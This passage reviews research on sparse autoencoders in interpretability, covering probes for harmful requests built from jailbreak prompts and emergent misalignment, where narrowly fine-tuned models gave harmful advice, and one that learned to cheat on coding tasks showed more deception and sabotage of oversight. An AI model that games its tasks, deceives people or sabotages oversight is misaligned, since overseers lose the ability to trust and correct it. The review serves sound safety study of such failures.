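By 2025, results on practical tasks looked contradictory, because SAEs performed worse than simple methods in some studies and led to new findings in others. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, presented at ICML 2026, attribute the difference to whether the researcher can name the relevant concept in advance. They argue that SAEs are strong tools for discovering unknown concepts, though they may be weak tools for acting on known ones. A familiar concept counts as unknown if the researcher doesn't know it is relevant. For example, a researcher may not know that surprise predicts how many people click on a headline.

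The distinction sorts the main published results as follows.

| Task | Concept known in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a given concept in a text | Yes | Logistic regression and prompting beat the SAE |
| Make a model's output contain a given concept | Yes | Prompting and fine-tuning beat the SAE |
| Remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons | Yes | Other methods beat the SAE |
| Find what predicts clicks on headlines | No | The SAE gave more significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting |
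| Find what a model represents while it writes a rhyme or adds two numbers | No | Latents suggested mechanisms, and further experiments supported the one for rhyme |

Peng and colleagues give two reasons for this pattern. First, if we already know the concept, we can use other tools, such as describing it in a prompt or training a classifier on the full activations with labelled examples. The SAE is at a disadvantage here because its reconstruction contains less information than those activations. Second, if we don't know the concept, we need a list of candidates, and few other methods supply one that is both rich enough and short enough to search. In the rhyme study, a model had just written a line ending in "grab it". Before it began the next line, one latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit" were active, and the model then ended the line with "rabbit". This suggested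 that the model had planned its rhyme, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model.

The other reason is that we can check a discovery without the SAE. Suppose a latent leads us to suspect that headlines about protests attract more clicks. We can label the headlines ourselves and count the clicks, and our count will be right even if the latent missed half of the protest headlines. If we instead used the latent to detect protest headlines, every one it missed would be an error in the result.

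The argument about checking is the stronger of the two. Much of this work can do without a theory of features because its final claims rest on fresh labels or a fresh experiment. But we can only check hypotheses that come from the dictionary. If the SAE has merged "cow" with "grass", neither concept has its own entry, and checking the other entries won't reveal that. The headline study also trained its SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise whole texts, to learn about headlines rather than to explain a network.

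The distinction is less reliable for predicting future results, because Peng and colleagues drew it from the same results it classifies. They acknowledge that SAEs have had some successes with known concepts, including removing concepts from image generators. A later comparison does fit the distinction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark in which researchers tried to control the language of a chat model's answers. Adding a direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5, while the corresponding SAE method scored 42.3. However, the two methods worked at different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

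### Harmful requests in new disguises

Smith and colleagues tested how well probes detect a known concept, whether a user's request is harmful, on data that differ from the training data. Probes are small classifiers that predict a label from a network's activations, and the team trained theirs on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe weights every coordinate of the activation, while a sparse SAE probe uses the strengths of only a few latents. The team expected the sparse probe to fit fewer accidental patterns and so do better on new data.

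Their training set of 4,046 prompts combined harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They made others innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The shifted set of 3,850 prompts used other collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocuous versions, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

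The team scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training set and 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes using about twenty latents could fit it and handle new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the shifted prompts. The gap was generally small, but the team had predicted that the latent probes would do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

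They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. The table shows how much performance this cost.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the original SAE, the loss on shifted prompts was about 27 times the loss on ordinary new prompts. Someone who tested only on ordinary prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction kept everything relevant. Smith and colleagues suggest that the SAE discards information about harmful intent. The probes may also have differed, because many directions can separate the training prompts, and training on reconstructions may produce one that transfers less well.

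The sparse probes may have failed for several reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the network. The SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as meaningful ones, in which case sparsity would not favor the meaningful ones. Smith and colleagues guess that several of these are true at once. Better training might fix the second problem, but the first would remain even with a perfect SAE, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

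Marks objected that the experiment doesn't really test SAEs. Even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, he argued, a classifier that uses only a few of the resulting concepts might not generalize any better. Another commenter pointed out that the network's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's. In that case a good SAE would find the network's concept and score lower on the benchmark, so a fairer test would use latents to predict what the network does, such as whether it refuses. One of the post's authors replied that the gap still counts against SAEs, since people need to detect harmful intent and a linear probe can detect it.

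The experiment also produced a small success of the kind Peng and colleagues would expect. The team found a latent for question marks among those that best separated the two training collections. Alpaca contained questions and HarmBench contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences from the data, which presumably also helped the linear probe that then beat the SAE.

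The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority because of several negative results, including their own and those from work on removing knowledge and on steering. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

### Probes on 113 tasks

A single task could be unusually unfavourable to SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard types of classifier on Gemma-2-9B's activations and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes to the options and measured whether test scores improved.

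The practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when data was plentiful and balanced, and average performance fell slightly. The SAE probes also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In the test with wrong training labels, the team compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe again had no advantage.

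To test the probes on shifted data, they changed the inputs for eight tasks after training. They changed the language of some texts, altered the spelling or form of names, and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the activations usually did better than the SAE probe. The comparison covered only eight tasks and one SAE, but its result agrees with Google DeepMind's.

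Kantamneni and colleagues then used the latents' human-readable labels, which a linear probe lacks, to choose which latents to keep. One task was to recognise English sentences that contain the phrase "living room". Of the eight latents that best separated the training examples, one was labelled "mentions of living rooms" and another concerned materials for scientific experiments. The team asked a language model to rank the eight by relevance, taking the coming shift in the data into account, and dropped the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. They concluded that a third task, identifying which historical figures were politicians, needed all eight latents.

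Marks thinks experiments like this, in which people use their understanding to keep or remove latents, are a fair test of interpretability. In similar earlier work, he and his colleagues took a classifier of biographies that relied on gender and removed the latents that seemed to concern gender. They didn't need labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Later, a much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, also did well. Marks says this made him less confident that removing latents would work on harder cases, though it didn't change the argument for trying.

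The same thing happened repeatedly to the team with the 113 tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising early results for SAEs disappeared once the team had looked hard for a strong alternative. The question-mark discovery may also be less special, because Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar faults in datasets by reading the texts on which an ordinary linear probe responded most strongly.

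### Sketches, paintings and difficult photographs

The most prominent positive result on shifted data comes from image models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on embeddings of photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They fitted one linear classifier to the original embeddings and another to the SAE latents, then tested both on four collections with the same classes but different kinds of images. They describe the result as a striking advantage for SAEs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when latents replaced the original embeddings.

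| Image model | Ordinary ImageNet | New photos | Sketches | Difficult photos | Paintings, cartoons and other art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.61 | +0.46 | +1.20 | +3.64 | −8.84 |
| CLIP | +2.18 | +2.38 | +0.33 | −2.51 | −1.77 |
| ResNet | −1.86 | −2.23 | −3.38 | −2.39 | −4.13 |

The latents did better in five of the twelve comparisons on shifted images. The largest change in the table is DINOv2's drop from 75.15% to 66.31% on art. CLIP gained about as much on new photos as on ordinary ImageNet, so the latents seem to have improved the classifier overall without making it noticeably more robust.

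The gain of 3.64 points for DINOv2 on difficult photos is harder to dismiss. Olson and colleagues also trained SAEs without a sparsity penalty and got results similar to those of the original embeddings, which suggests that sparsity contributed to the gain. But they didn't have the computing resources to tune the classifiers extensively, and they say that tuning might improve the original embeddings' scores. Their classifiers use all the latents, while the language-model probes use only a few, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Nothing in the method explains why it helped DINOv2 on sketches but hurt it badly on paintings.

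### A class the SAE never saw

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes a more mathematical approach. It treats a concept as a set of examples, a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires, and a combination of latents as the set of inputs on which all of them fire. From these definitions, it derives which concepts ReLU latents can represent.

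Each such latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the activations lie on a line, with examples of a concept near 0 and other inputs near −1 and 1. No single latent can separate the concept from the rest, but two can, if one fires to the right of −½ and the other to the left of ½. Now suppose that the concept's examples lie near −1 and 1 and the other inputs near 0. Any latent that fires at both −1 and 1 also fires at 0, so no combination can work. In general, some finite combination of latents can isolate a concept exactly when

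$$\operatorname{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{D}=\varnothing,$$

where $C$ is the set of the concept's examples, $\operatorname{Conv}(C)$ is the smallest convex region that contains them, and $\overline D$ is the set of all other inputs together with its limit points. This tells us which latents could exist, but training may not produce them.

On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, a linear classifier reached an F1 score of 0.998 with the original embeddings, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for TopK SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs. The 0.998 was measured on the classifier's own training images, so the comparison doesn't test generalization. Zhang and colleagues add that the methods didn't receive the same supervision. The comparison does show that information that is easy to read from the embeddings can be hard to read from a few latents.

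A better test of generalization came from leaving one class, a fish called the tench, out of the SAE's training data. They then looked for latents that could detect it anyway:

| SAE type | F1 for tench, class included in training | F1 for tench, class left out |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

A single TopK latent achieved the score of 0.98 when the training data included the tench class. Without that class, the best result came from combining latents that had formed for other things. The combination of ReLU latents was right 94% of the time when it identified a tench, but it found only 61% of them. So a dictionary can partly cover a concept that was absent from its training data. The test was favourable, though, because the tench is the easiest of the ten classes to separate in the original embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues used labelled examples to choose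 the combinations.

The same study shows that a label's score on held-out data can mislead when the mix of examples isn't realistic. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the team looked for the most specific latent that fired on most words beginning with a given letter. The latent for "b" also fired on strings such as "getBean" and "listBox". A language model labeled this latent with a short rule for when it fires. The rule scored 0.93 on a held-out sample with a fixed number of words from each group, but only 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary, which the language model also hadn't seen.

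### Personas that spread from narrow training

In all of these tests, researchers trained a new classifier on top of a network. Two other lines of work study how the network itself generalizes. Both concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, after researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

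Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE to look for the cause. The team, at OpenAI, trained the SAE on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o while the model read text from its pretraining data. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad code or bad advice and ran the original and the copies on 44 prompts that might elicit misbehaviour. Of the SAE's 2.1 million latents, they kept the 1,000 whose average strength had risen most. They then tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations,

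$$x' = x+\alpha\,d_i,$$

and watching how the answers changed. Ten latents stood out. Adding them made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting them made the misaligned copies behave better.

The strongest of the ten, which the team calls the "toxic persona" latent, activates on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many such characters during pretraining. A character who gives bad advice makes the fine-tuning data more probable, so fine-tuning would strengthen that character, including its other behaviour.

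This is an informal account of how training data shape a network's structure and how that structure shapes its behaviour on new inputs. It came from looking at latents, and the steering experiments support it. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning strengthens a general persona rather than a narrow habit of giving bad car advice, which would also fit the data. The ten latents also don't account for everything. When the team measured several types of misbehaviour separately, no single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

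In one comparison, the rise in the toxic persona latent separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. This is partly because the team had selected latents by how much they rose in nine misaligned models. The team learned more by mixing good and bad training data. With only 5% bad data, the latent was already substantially more active, but the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. The score rose above zero when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

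Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning. But the models with 5% bad data had passed the test, so the latent may have revealed misbehaviour too rare for 44 prompts to catch, or it may have risen without affecting behaviour. Another of their models somewhat supports the first reading. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, it also scored zero on the main test although the latent had risen, and other tests showed more deception and sabotage of oversight. To use the latent as an alarm, however, we'd need to know how large a rise matters, and at present we could learn that only from models whose behaviour we have already measured.

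The team acknowledges that the conditions were favourable. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was easy to detect, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. They don't know how well they could have identified which of those 100 mattered without a test for the misbehaviour.

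### A replication in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using SAEs that other researchers had published. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of its answers to open-ended questions misaligned. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on good advice in the same fields.

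The main result held up. Similar latents became more active in all four models, including some for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and latents for refusal and safety became less active. In Gemma 3, steering with a single latent produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, a higher rate than any fine-tuning had produced. In Gemma 2, subtracting one latent from the misaligned models reduced the rate to about 1%.

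In their replication, Vetter and colleagues also measured how well researchers can pick the important latents in advance. They selected about 30 candidates per model by reading the labels of the latents that had shifted most between the bad and good versions. Only 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when added. The labels did help, since random latents from the same group almost never had an effect. In the three models for which they report this comparison, the average best rate was between 2.2% and 4.6% for the selected latents and at most 0.2% for the random ones. But the size of a latent's shift didn't predict its effect, and how strongly a latent caused misalignment didn't predict how well it could remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the latents that caused misalignment most strongly didn't consistently repair the misaligned models.

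They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the harmful latents, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, as it should have if the latents captured what fine-tuning responds to. Training did change the models' behaviour when the team first had a language model turn the same content into questions and answers.

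This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to filter training data with latents. A latent's activity indicates what a document is about, but the effect of training on that document evidently also depends on something else, such as its format or phrasing. Susceptibilities are meant to measure that effect, though nobody has yet shown that they would work for personas in a model of this size.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

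Researchers who know which concept they want a model to avoid can also intervene during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen directions from the model's activations, so the model has to fit the data without them. These directions can come from an SAE. Vetter and colleagues list this method among the proposed defences against emergent misalignment and credit it to Casademunt and colleagues.

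The cow classifier shows why this could change generalization without any new data. With weight $a$ on "cow" and $b$ on "grass", its loss on the training photos with a cow was $(a+b-1)^2$. Gradient descent from $a=b=0$ changes both weights equally and ends at $a=b=\tfrac12$, so a cow on a beach gets an output of only ½. If we remove the grass direction $v$ from each activation $x$ during training,

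$$x' = x-(v\cdot x)\,v,$$

the activation $u+v$ becomes $u$, and the loss becomes $(a-1)^2$. Training then ends at $a=1$ and $b=0$, and the classifier recognises the cow on the beach.

This works only if the dictionary has a separate direction for grass and we recognise it as a shortcut. If the SAE has merged the two features into one latent, removing its direction from $u+v$ leaves nothing, and the classifier can't learn about cows. The method can also fail if another direction carries the same information, such as a latent for "green background", because the classifier can learn to use that instead. We could discover any of these failures by testing the classifier on beach photos, but if we had those, we could have included them in the training data.

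### When nobody has the data for a test

That last problem limits how far we can judge latents by results. If we can test a hypothesis based on a latent with an experiment, we don't need a theory to trust the outcome, as with the rhyme study and the question marks in the jailbreak data. But the experiments on new data show how poorly researchers can predict which latents will work. After their prediction about sparse probes failed, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe. Wang and colleagues had to test 1,000 latents to find ten. Vetter and colleagues had those results to guide them, but four out of five of their candidates still had no effect.

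A search like this is practical when the behaviour is known and easy to measure. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in other cases. He attributes about 35% of it to discovering unexpected problems, and more to cases where people know what they are worried about but have no data that isolates it. In one of his examples, a model might tell people either what it believes is correct or what they believe is correct. The answers differ only when those beliefs differ, and in those cases people may not be able to tell which answer is right, so they can't label the examples that would distinguish the two mechanisms.

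A latent could help here if it kept its meaning on the examples that nobody can label. The usual tests can't confirm this because they require labels for those examples. We'd have to rely on an argument for why the latent should keep its meaning, and critics say that kind of argument is missing. One commenter doubted that such cases will be common, since a developer who has the resources for a large interpretability effort could use them to create the missing data instead. That seems right for gender in biographies or grass in photographs, but it's less convincing for a model whose answers people can no longer check.

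## Do the latents describe the trained network, or the data and the method?

A latent might keep its meaning on new inputs because the network still uses a matching feature there. But a latent also depends on the text researchers ran through the network and on the SAE's design. If text and design account for most of what SAEs find, a theory linking latents to the network's generalization has little to explain. Several teams have tried to separate these influences by randomizing one part of the setup and checking how much worse the results get.

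### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the model before its first training step. For others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token got a different vector each time it appeared.

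A language model then wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE and used each label to judge which marked tokens had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality showed broadly the same pattern.

This is less strange than it sounds, because a random network can pass on sparse structure that is already in its input. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum $x=\sum_i a_iw_i$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

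$$Wx=\sum_i a_i\,(Ww_i),$$

which has the same features at the same strengths, only in new directions. Text supplies such structure, since any given word is absent most of the time. Real layers are not just matrices, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, random networks with ReLUs also seemed to preserve sparse structure or even add to it. An SAE trained on a random network may therefore describe it correctly. There is just nothing learned to describe.

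So a high average label score can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned. Defenders of SAEs reply that this is partly a problem with the scoring, because latents that fire on a single token are the easiest to label, and SAEs on random networks have plenty of them. Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this. For each latent, they computed the entropy of the tokens that activated it most, which is low if the latent responds to only one or a few tokens. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it was generally lower and the latents didn't become more complex with depth.

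Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work that did find a difference. Label scores distinguished trained from random weights in the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, and SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. But among the Pythia models, the gap was smaller in larger models, so the score is least informative for the models people most want to understand. Heap and colleagues claim only that these averages fail to show SAEs finding anything extra in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing extra there.

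### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network unchanged and altered the SAE. They started with artificial data in which each activation had 100 entries and was the sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200 with random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their settings matched the data. The most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000.

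A BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch of inputs rather than for each input, explained 71% of the variance in these activations. Yet it recovered only 297 of the features (9%), counting a feature as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. A JumpReLU SAE recovered 225. Both found almost exclusively the most common features.

The lack of training examples for rare features can't fully explain the poor recovery, because both SAEs did even worse when all features were equally common, recovering three out of 3,200. In a later revision, however, plain TopK recovered 43% of the features at unequal frequencies and 99.9% at equal ones. The equal-frequency problem was therefore solvable, but most of the architectures didn't solve it. TopK also did much better than ReLU and JumpReLU on Tang and colleagues' benchmark. The recovery experiment shows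 that good reconstruction can't be taken as a sign of recovery, but "SAEs recover 9% of features" is too broad a summary.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
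- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, so training can adjust a latent's threshold and direction but not the pattern it responds to.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active at a time. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a concept, and random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

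| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. But this conclusion depends on choosing the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches trained SAEs on all of them. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were better by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

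The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. The constraint allows

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So training can still point each latent a long way towards something useful. Tightening the limit to 0.95 leaves room for a similarity of about 0.31, and the editing score then fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, so the objection doesn't dispose of the result.

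A bigger problem with reading the two decoder baselines as random dictionaries is that their encoders train freely. The encoders learn which inputs activate each latent, and label scores and probing depend only on those activations. So it is not very surprising that soft-frozen latents got an average label score of 0.88, against 0.90 for trained ones. When the team froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. For most latents to be readable, what they respond to evidently has to be learned, even if their directions don't have to be.

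The editing results also need care because the score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing should therefore score about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, the trained SAE scored 0.527, compared with 0.485 for a frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance. Only the middle layer of Gemma gives an informative comparison.

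Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs. That criticism holds up well. If a dictionary with mostly random directions can score 0.73 on editing, a score of 0.72 is poor evidence that someone has found the network's own directions.

### Different seeds, different latents

Ordinary SAEs start from random weights too, and if the activations determined the latents, the starting point wouldn't matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, each time maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both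 pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 latents each, shared 42% of their latents. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. So a researcher who trains one SAE will miss some readable latents that another seed would have produced. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space but shouldn't be taken as a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

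The percentages reflect the SAEs as much as the network. Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them fire at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also reports that overlap between seeds grows with training, reaching about 20% after 200 million activations at a stricter threshold of 0.9. But when two SAEs started from identical weights and saw the data in a different order, their overlap fell to 30% as training continued. They still agreed more than SAEs with different seeds, presumably in part because they shared a starting point.

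The training data may affect the latents even more than the seed does. A forum post, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, compared SAEs trained under several settings and found that changing the dataset altered the set of latents the most.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best answer to the seed results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each latent, the probability that a similar one appears in another run. The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Many recurred almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the network's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team chose that ratio because unstable latents fire less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39%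 of labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that even the unstable latents aren't noise. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with three latents 120° apart, and a second SAE does the same but with its latents turned by 60°. Each latent's closest match in the other SAE is 60° away, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them count as shared even though both SAEs describe the same plane. In the real SAEs, unstable latents from different runs did occupy similar regions of the activation space. But those regions were large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable latents, so knowing that a latent lies in the region does little to narrow down its direction.

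Paulo and Belrose's result still means that one training run can't give a complete list of units, but researchers can train several SAEs and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs this way and lost almost nothing in reconstruction. However, recurring latents don't necessarily describe the trained network. A latent could recur because the word it responds to is common in the text, and then we would expect it to recur in SAEs trained on a random network too.

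### Latents that divide further

Changing the size of the dictionary raises a related doubt. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find units that are both complete and indivisible. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace a similar latent already there. Others improved the smaller SAE when added, which means it had been incomplete.

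"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are indivisible by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions in the first SAE's dictionary. A latent for "Einstein" was roughly a sum of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Latents in large SAEs often broke down into combinations of latents from smaller ones.

This makes it hard to treat the latents of any particular SAE as a network's basic units. It also doesn't show that the smaller parts are the basic units, because a meta-SAE is also trained to find sparse sums and would divide "Einstein" this way even if the network never uses "scientist" separately when it processes the name. Leask and colleagues think SAEs can still be useful and suggest choosing a size that suits the task. That is reasonable advice for exploring a model, but a theory of generalization would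 first have to specify a dictionary size.

### What each encoder can single out

Researchers also choose the encoder, and the choice limits which concepts can have a latent. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that ReLU and TopK both replace the encoder's raw output $v$ with the nearest point $g(v)$ in some allowed set $\mathcal S$:

$$g(v)=\underset{\pi\in\mathcal S}{\arg\min}\;\|\pi-v\|^2 .$$

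For ReLU, $\mathcal S$ contains every list without negative numbers. TopK also limits the list to $k$ nonzero entries. If $v=(3,1,-2)$, ReLU gives $(3,1,0)$, and TopK with $k=1$ gives $(3,0,0)$.

A ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else, as Zhang and colleagues' example of points on a line showed. The same holds for JumpReLU. If a network stores size as a strength along one direction, a single latent of either kind can pick out "large" but not "medium".

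TopK keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $v$. If we leave out the bias terms, doubling an activation doubles every entry of $v$, so the same latents stay active. A TopK latent can therefore distinguish concepts by their angle but not by their strength alone. For example, "medium" and "large" would activate the same latents if they differed only in strength. TopK also uses $k$ latents for every input, although some concepts vary in one dimension and others in several.

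Both awkward kinds of concept seem to exist. Hindupur and colleagues cite work in which language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, and small recurrent networks store information in a vector's magnitude. They designed a new SAE, SpaDE, to handle both kinds, and report that it finds concepts that standard SAEs miss.

If an SAE has no latent for a concept, the concept may still be in the network in a shape that the encoder can't isolate. Two architectures can also produce different latents without either being wrong. An encoder whose assumptions fit a concept may still recover it well, so the latents that do appear need not be artefacts. One response is to choose an encoder that suits the network, as Hindupur and colleagues recommend, but this requires knowing how the network arranges its concepts, which is much of what people wanted to learn from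 SAEs.

### Many latents on one circle

Another difficulty comes from feature manifolds, which are features whose values form a curve or a surface instead of varying along a single direction. In a small experiment in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Two dimensions are enough to describe a circle, but the SAEs kept lowering their loss by covering it with more latents, each active on a shorter arc.

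The penalty explains why. Suppose that $n$ latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1. A point halfway between two neighbours is at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each. To rebuild it exactly, both latents must fire at a strength $s$ with $2s\cos(\pi/n)=1$, so the penalty is

$$2s=\frac{1}{\cos(\pi/n)} .$$

This is 1.41 with 4 latents, 1.08 with 8, and 1.01 with 24. The improvement gets smaller each time, but dozens of latents can fit on the circle before the improvement stops.

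An SAE with a fixed number of latents then has to divide them between tiling common manifolds and representing rarer features. Let feature $i$ occur with probability $p_i$, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss on it when it has $n_i$ of the $N$ latents. Michaud and colleagues look for the division that minimises $\sum_i p_iL_i(n_i)$. If each feature is just present or absent, one latent is enough for it, and the best SAE covers the $N$ most common features. With manifolds the result can be very different. Suppose that $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that $L_i(n_i)=n_i^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, which gives

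$$n_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)} .$$

If $\beta<\alpha$, the number of latents per feature falls so fast from common features to rare ones that the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the SAE becomes. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only like $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. In one simulation, a single common manifold caused an SAE with 100 million latents to cover only 3 million features.

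Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real networks, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ in them. The model also assumes that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, which absorption already contradicts. When they also let the points vary in their distance from the centre, the tiling stopped early. The problem may therefore be minor if real manifolds vary in the same way. Heavy tiling should be detectable, because neighbouring latents would be nearly parallel. With 24 latents on a circle, for example, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97. The team looked at how close the nearest neighbours are in SAEs for language and vision models and found differences between them, but this didn't settle the question.

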